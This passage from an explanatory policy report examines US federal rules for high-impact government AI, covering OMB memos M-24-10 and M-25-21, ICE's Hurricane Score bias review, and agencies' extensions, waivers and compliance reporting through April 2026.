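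None of these three factors is a protected trait, but the travel document could be a proxy for nationality, since some governments issue passports to their citizens abroad more readily than others. Someone has to check the results as well as the inputs to find out whether this matters.

Hysen's review found that ICE was not doing enough of this. His team and ICE then compared the scores with what people had actually done to see whether accuracy varied meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen reported that the score "does not exhibit demographic bias" and concluded that it met every requirement of M-24-10.

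Comparing the scores with real outcomes was the right kind of test. The people scored had been released, so ICE could observe who absconded, which it could not have done for people in detention. But Hysen published no figures with his conclusion. He did not state how many cases the team examined, how accurate the score was for any group, or how large a difference the team would have considered meaningful. He also did not list race among the traits tested.

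The missing figures matter because a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 abscond and 800 comply. In the first group, the model wrongly gives high scores to 100 people who comply and misses 100 who abscond. In the second, it wrongly gives high scores to 180 who comply and misses 20 who abscond. The model is 80% accurate for both groups, but a person who complies has a 12.5% chance of a wrongly high score in the first group and a 22.5% chance in the second. Hysen's team may have checked for this disparity, but "accuracy" alone does not rule it out.

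The scores may also create a feedback loop. If a high score leads to closer supervision, ICE may detect more violations, which the model then counts in the next score. Comparing scores with recorded outcomes would not easily reveal this loop if the supervision had affected which violations were recorded.

Just Security criticized Hysen for answering only the question about bias. A model that was equally inaccurate for every nationality could still pass a bias test. DHS's inventory also listed the risks that the model would give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond and that its training data would not represent the people being scored. For these risks, DHS said only generally that ICE identified them through error analysis and performance monitoring and fixed them if necessary.

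Hysen also did not mention notice, appeals or opt-outs when discussing the score. He granted no waivers for any deployed use, and the score does not obviously fall within the exemption for fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations. ICE either offered people a way to opt out of the score or considered an opt-out impracticable or inconsistent with other law, but Hysen did not say which.

### What M-25-21 kept

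M-25-21 has a single list of seven practices for all high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. An official must now sign the impact assessment to accept the risk. The list does not show all the changes to the individual safeguards.

| Safeguard | M-24-10, for rights-impacting AI | M-25-21, for high-impact AI |
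|---|---|---|
| Testing for gaps between groups | Required | Not expressly required |
| Reducing discrimination | Required, including for harmful bias that was legal | "Appropriate mitigations" |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Required | Part of general monitoring, where feasible |
| Consultation | Required for affected communities; for the wider public, where appropriate | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
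| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, subject to other law and policy | Dropped |
| Human reconsideration | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exemptions and waivers | Dropped, except in exempt pilots, when possible |

M-25-21 is broader than M-24-10 in one way, because it also requires appeals and public feedback for AI that affects only safety.

Friedler and Selbst were struck more by the continuity between the two memos than by the changes. The definition of AI is the same, agencies still have Chief AI Officers, and they must still stop using AI that does not comply. Friedler had a part in the earlier memo, which gives her some reason to see its influence in the later one, but the two texts support their view.

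They identify two real shifts, one away from individual rights and the other away from concern about unequal treatment. The new memo drops notice and opt-outs, and it no longer contains the words "equity" or "bias". They admit that some cuts are hard to interpret because the new memo is also about a third shorter, at roughly 9,700 words instead of 14,700. Shortening alone might explain the loss of a separate instruction to monitor for discrimination, but it does not explain the removal of every mention of bias.

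President Trump's Executive Order 14281 rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory if it falls much harder on a protected group. Friedler and Selbst argue that the order misstates current law. They also consider disparate impact much more important for algorithms than the theory based on treating people differently because of a protected trait. Because the focus has narrowed to unlawful discrimination, an agency that follows the president's view may not count a gap in error rates between groups as something it has to fix.

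The administration gave general reasons for the revision. Executive Order 14179, which ordered it, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In M-25-21, Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that held back innovation and to keep precautions proportionate to risk. He also promised strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. He did not explain why notice or opt-outs were unnecessary.

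The argument about bureaucracy has some force for opt-outs, because OMB had qualified that requirement so heavily that an agency determined to avoid it probably could. The argument is much weaker for notice, because an agency that denies someone a benefit usually has to write to that person anyway, and adding a sentence about the AI would take little effort. The right to appeal is also less useful without notice, since people who do not know that AI contributed to a decision are unlikely to challenge the AI's part in it.

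Dropping the requirement to test for differences between groups may matter most, because someone with a high Hurricane Score has no way of knowing how the model treats other nationalities. ICE agreed in 2024 to keep testing the score for bias, and M-25-21 still requires the agency to look, where feasible, for effects that may violate civil rights law. But OMB no longer expressly requires the comparison between groups that Hysen's office found lacking.

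## Stopping, extending or waiving, and what agencies reported

For each covered use of AI, an agency had until December 1, 2024, to apply every required practice, get an extension from OMB, or get a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer. Otherwise it had to stop using the AI until it complied. Young told the Chief AI Officers to use the months before the deadline to fix systems that might not comply, if necessary by asking vendors for updated documentation or tests. Vendors did not have to help, and DHS, for example, still lacked some of the information it needed at the deadline.

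### Extensions and waivers

An extension gave an agency up to one more year for a particular use that could not feasibly meet the requirements in time. The agency had to explain in its request why it could not comply, describe how it was reducing the risk in the meantime and set out a plan for applying all the practices. Requests were due to OMB by October 15, almost seven weeks before the compliance deadline, and OMB would not renew an extension.

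The Chief AI Officer could waive one or more specific practices for an AI use without OMB's consent. The officer first had to find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and setting, that applying the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground leaves more to the officer's judgment than the first, which might fit an AI that controls a dam if testing it in a real flood would endanger people downstream.

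As with a determination, the officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to certify the waiver every year and publish a summary with the reasons. The officer could revoke a waiver at any time. OMB did not require agencies to publish their reasons for seeking an extension.

Suppose the agency with the hypothetical fraud tool had done everything except compare error rates between demographic groups. If it had requested an extension by mid-October, it could use the extension to finish the comparison. Its Chief AI Officer could waive the comparison only if they found that doing it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Being behind schedule would not meet either condition. Without an extension or waiver, the agency had to stop using the tool until it had the results.

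### The inventory form

Agencies reported stopped uses, extensions and waivers mainly through their AI use case inventories. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), issued on August 14, told them to complete an online form for each use case by December 16 and then post the releasable answers on their websites. They could not withhold a use case to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. They also had to keep retired use cases in the inventory and mark them as retired.

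The form had 13 questions about safeguards, which agencies answered only for covered uses. Eleven were multiple choice, such as whether the agency had requested an extension, conducted an impact assessment, obtained an independent evaluation or set up a way to appeal. Agencies had to write their own answers to the other two questions, one about the main risks and how they had identified them, and one about steps to detect and reduce disparities between groups.

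This format made the results easy to add up. But a "yes" on independent evaluation does not show who did the evaluation or what they found. OMB did not ask about operator training, although it was one of the nine practices for every covered use. Even so, the form was much more detailed than the previous year's. At DHS, the number of fields for each use rose from 17 to 54, according to Hysen.

### 227 covered uses and 206 extensions

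OMB's first government-wide count came out in mid-December. The *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a web page from the council of agencies' chief information officers (the CIO Council), reports that agencies had identified 227 covered uses as of December 16. It also reports that 206 covered uses had received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often asked for more time to obtain independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments.

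OMB had considered the agencies' reasons and plans, and whether refusing would interrupt critical government services by forcing the AI offline. That last test is sensible for a hospital, but it also means that the more an agency depended on an AI, the stronger its case for running it without all the safeguards. The council did not say how many requests OMB refused, if any.

A month later, Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, published figures that looked much better. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025) wrote that as of December 16 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal, opt out, or both. She also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", although it had granted 206.

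The two sets of figures are compatible because missing a single practice was enough to require an extension. Rights-impacting AI had to meet 15 practices. If, hypothetically, each practice were in place for 90% of uses and the gaps fell at random, only about 21% of uses would have all 15. The other 79% would need an extension or a waiver, or have to be stopped. In reality the gaps probably cluster in the same neglected systems, so more than 21% of uses would be fully compliant.

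By Martorana's percentages, at most 45 of the 227 uses lacked an impact assessment and at most 68 lacked an evaluation. Even if no use lacked both, these gaps would account for only 113 extensions. Some of the other extensions may have involved appeals and opt-outs, which more than half of rights-impacting uses lacked. But agencies had to offer those only where practicable, so their absence was not always a violation.

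Timing probably explains some of the difference too. Agencies requested extensions by mid-October, and Martorana's figures show the situation two months later. An agency that asked for more time to finish an impact assessment could have finished it by then and still appeared among the 206.

### Why 206 out of 227 is the wrong ratio

At least eight of the 206 extensions in the December figures were for uses that were not among the 227 covered uses listed, so dividing the two figures, which gives 91%, overstates the share of listed uses that had an extension. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports that DHS accounted for 34 of the 227. DHS had only five extensions, so at least 29 of its listed uses did not have one. That leaves at most 198 listed uses that could have had one, eight fewer than the number of extensions.

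The Justice Department is the most likely explanation. It is not among the 37 agencies in the December version of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), but it would have had to request any extensions in October, like the other agencies. Some extensions may also have covered uses that agencies reported to OMB but withheld from the public.

The 227 is also an awkward denominator because, as FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) pointed out, the inventories include uses that agencies were still planning or had already retired, and an agency did not need an extension for an AI it was not using.

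OMB's updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) put the total number of covered uses at 351 as of January 23, 2025. Four more agencies had reported by then. Justice's 124 covered uses account for the entire increase, because the Education Department, the Transportation Department and the National Credit Union Administration listed none. If all 206 extensions belonged to uses on the January list, and OMB had granted no others, 59% of covered uses had one, which is a better estimate than 91%.

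| Agency | AI uses listed, January 23, 2025 | Covered uses |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 |
| Justice | 240 | 124 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 |
| US Agency for International Development | 137 | 17 |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 |
| Interior | 180 | 0 |
| Transportation | 66 | 0 |
| Commerce | 57 | 0 |
| 32 other agencies | 747 | 18 |
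| Total | 2,133 | 351 |

Education, State and NASA also reported no covered uses. These zeros are hard to interpret because each agency classified its own uses. Some of these agencies may use AI only for research and office work, but the totals also depend on how strictly each agency read the definitions. Health and Human Services listed more AI uses than any other agency but classified only four as covered.

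### What Veterans Affairs and Justice said

VA and Justice must have held most of the extensions. Even if DHS had five and every covered use at every other agency had one, those would total only 53. The remaining 153 or more belonged to VA and Justice, unless some extensions covered uses missing from the public list.

Neither department appears to have explained its extensions publicly. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the department was following OMB's guidance and used independent reviews, human oversight and monitoring. The spokesperson also said a large proportion of VA's AI uses were medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Most of VA's covered uses were for health care, and turning off a cleared device in a hospital could harm patients. FDA-cleared devices have already been through outside testing, but clearance does not show how well they work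 for VA's own patients, which OMB's real-world test was meant to measure.

The Department of Justice published less. In website notes last updated on January 21, 2025, its *AI Inventory* described information about risk mitigation as "forthcoming" and stated that the department had withheld some details as sensitive for law enforcement. The notes do not mention extensions, but they suggest that Justice classified its AI cautiously. It had applied OMB's presumptions, and it noted that its litigation software was used in rights-impacting contexts, although the AI features varied and some might not affect rights. Justice had begun writing a department-wide policy for that software.

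### Homeland Security's five extensions

DHS gave the clearest account of any large agency. Hysen reported that 24 of the department's 29 deployed covered uses complied and that OMB had extended the deadline for the other five to December 1, 2025. He granted no waivers for deployed uses.

CBP operated four of the five:

- CBP Translate, the translation app.
- Babel, which searches social media and other public sources for information about people whom officers have already identified as being of interest.
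- Fivecast ONYX, which does similar searches. DHS planned to drop it in 2025 because of its budget.
- The Passive Body Scanner, which looks for weapons and other concealed objects on pedestrians and can lead to a pat-down.

The fifth was the Video Analysis Tool, which Homeland Security Investigations uses to pick out faces in lawfully obtained video. Investigators can then compare the faces with federal databases. DHS said it did not use this tool for immigration enforcement.

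Hysen said DHS needed more information from vendors about where the data came from, how they had trained the models, how accurate the models were, and how their performance would be monitored over time. He did not say which information was missing for which tool, so it is unclear whether the body scanner lacked accuracy figures or just a description of its training data. He expected all five tools to comply well before the extensions ended.

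Just Security criticized DHS's inventory for giving only the end date of each extension and, in two cases, a note that required documentation was missing. It said DHS should explain why each system had missed the deadline and was too important to switch off. It expressed particular concern about Babel and Fivecast ONYX, because their extensions left the public without information about either tool's risks or how DHS was managing them.

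The complaint is fair, though OMB deserves more of the blame than DHS. Hysen's post named the systems and gave a general reason, which was more than OMB required. But DHS had already given OMB a detailed justification with each request, so publishing a short version, as agencies had to do for waivers, would have taken little extra work.

OMB's list shows 34 covered uses for DHS, five fewer than Hysen's 39, and neither OMB nor Hysen explained the difference. The number of extensions was also five, which may be a coincidence. OMB's list was broader overall, with 183 DHS entries against the 158 active uses Hysen counted, so its scope doesn't explain the lower number of covered uses.

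### Whether any agency stopped

No agency appears to have publicly reported stopping an AI use in December 2024 because it failed the minimum practices. Hysen wrote that ICE would have had to shut down the Hurricane Score if it had not complied, but he found that it complied. DHS retired one covered use after December 1, but had never deployed it. Fivecast ONYX was being phased out for lack of money.

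Agencies may have stopped some uses without announcing it. The inventory form had a field for the date an agency retired an AI, but none for the reason. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) found that VA had moved to retire almost a third of the uses in its 2024 inventory by the time it published the next one. Some of those may have failed to meet the practices, and others may have been old or unpopular. With so many extensions available, few agencies would have had to decide whether to stop a use in 2024.

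### The extensions after April 2025

Vought's M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, almost eight months before the DHS extensions were due to end. It gave agencies 365 days to document the new safeguards for high-impact AI. It again required them to safely discontinue any noncompliant use, and it kept both grounds for a waiver. Its rules on deadlines and waivers contain no procedure for extensions and do not mention the ones OMB had already granted.

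Those extensions presumably lapsed with the old memo, because the duty they postponed no longer existed. OMB had promised not to allow anyone more than one extra year, but a noncompliant use that still counted as high-impact now had until April 3, 2026, four months after the longest extension would have ended.

VA's Chief AI Officer, Charles Worthington, welcomed the change. In internal emails that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released, he told colleagues that the new memo kept many of the old requirements in slimmer form and streamlined VA's obligations "quite a bit".

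In 2024, OMB asked agencies for information about determinations, extensions and waivers. The corresponding list in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) mentions waivers but not extensions. OMB does not seem to have published how many of the 206 uses eventually complied.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

When the new deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it. Their replies, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, did not always match the agencies' inventories.

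| Agency | Reply to FedScoop | Updated inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place; any noncompliant use paused or discontinued | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Noncompliant uses removed; safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring still in progress and independent review unfinished for that use |
| Veterans Affairs | Complied | Safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
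| State | No uses decommissioned | One high-impact use retired after a pilot; no information on appeals for the other two |
| General Services Administration | No uses terminated for noncompliance | No risk levels |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its uses | One use reclassified as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use lacked some practices |
| Energy | None | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact |

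Labor and NASA came closest to reporting that they had enforced the stop rule. Neither named the AI it had stopped, and Labor's earlier inventory had not given risk levels, so outsiders could not identify the uses. VA's four changes are easier to see, but an agency can move a tool back to pre-deployment for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

Reclassifying a use also removed the obligation to comply. Energy reclassified two general-purpose Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the environmental agency reclassified a records management system. These seem unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety, so their original classification may well have been wrong. The Small Business Administration had nothing to reclassify because it had identified no high-impact uses, and it had no process for identifying them.

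Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Energy's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review of a tool that finds lessons learned in documents. Energy classified that tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected waivers to become more common as agencies refined their approach. Whether they do may depend on how strictly outsiders check classifications, since an agency has little reason to waive a practice if it can decide the practice does not apply.

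Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and DHS neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Justice and DHS together had listed 158 covered uses in January 2025, 45% of the government's total.

DHS had some excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days and an earlier one had lasted 43 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, rejected that excuse because everyone had known the date for a year. Anex-Ries said agencies had had two years' warning, because they had been working on largely the same safeguards since March 2024. Anex-Ries's argument is the stronger one for systems DHS was already using in 2024, but it is weaker for Mobile Fortify, which ICE introduced only after M-25-21 had taken effect. Even so, ICE knew the rules before it deployed the app.
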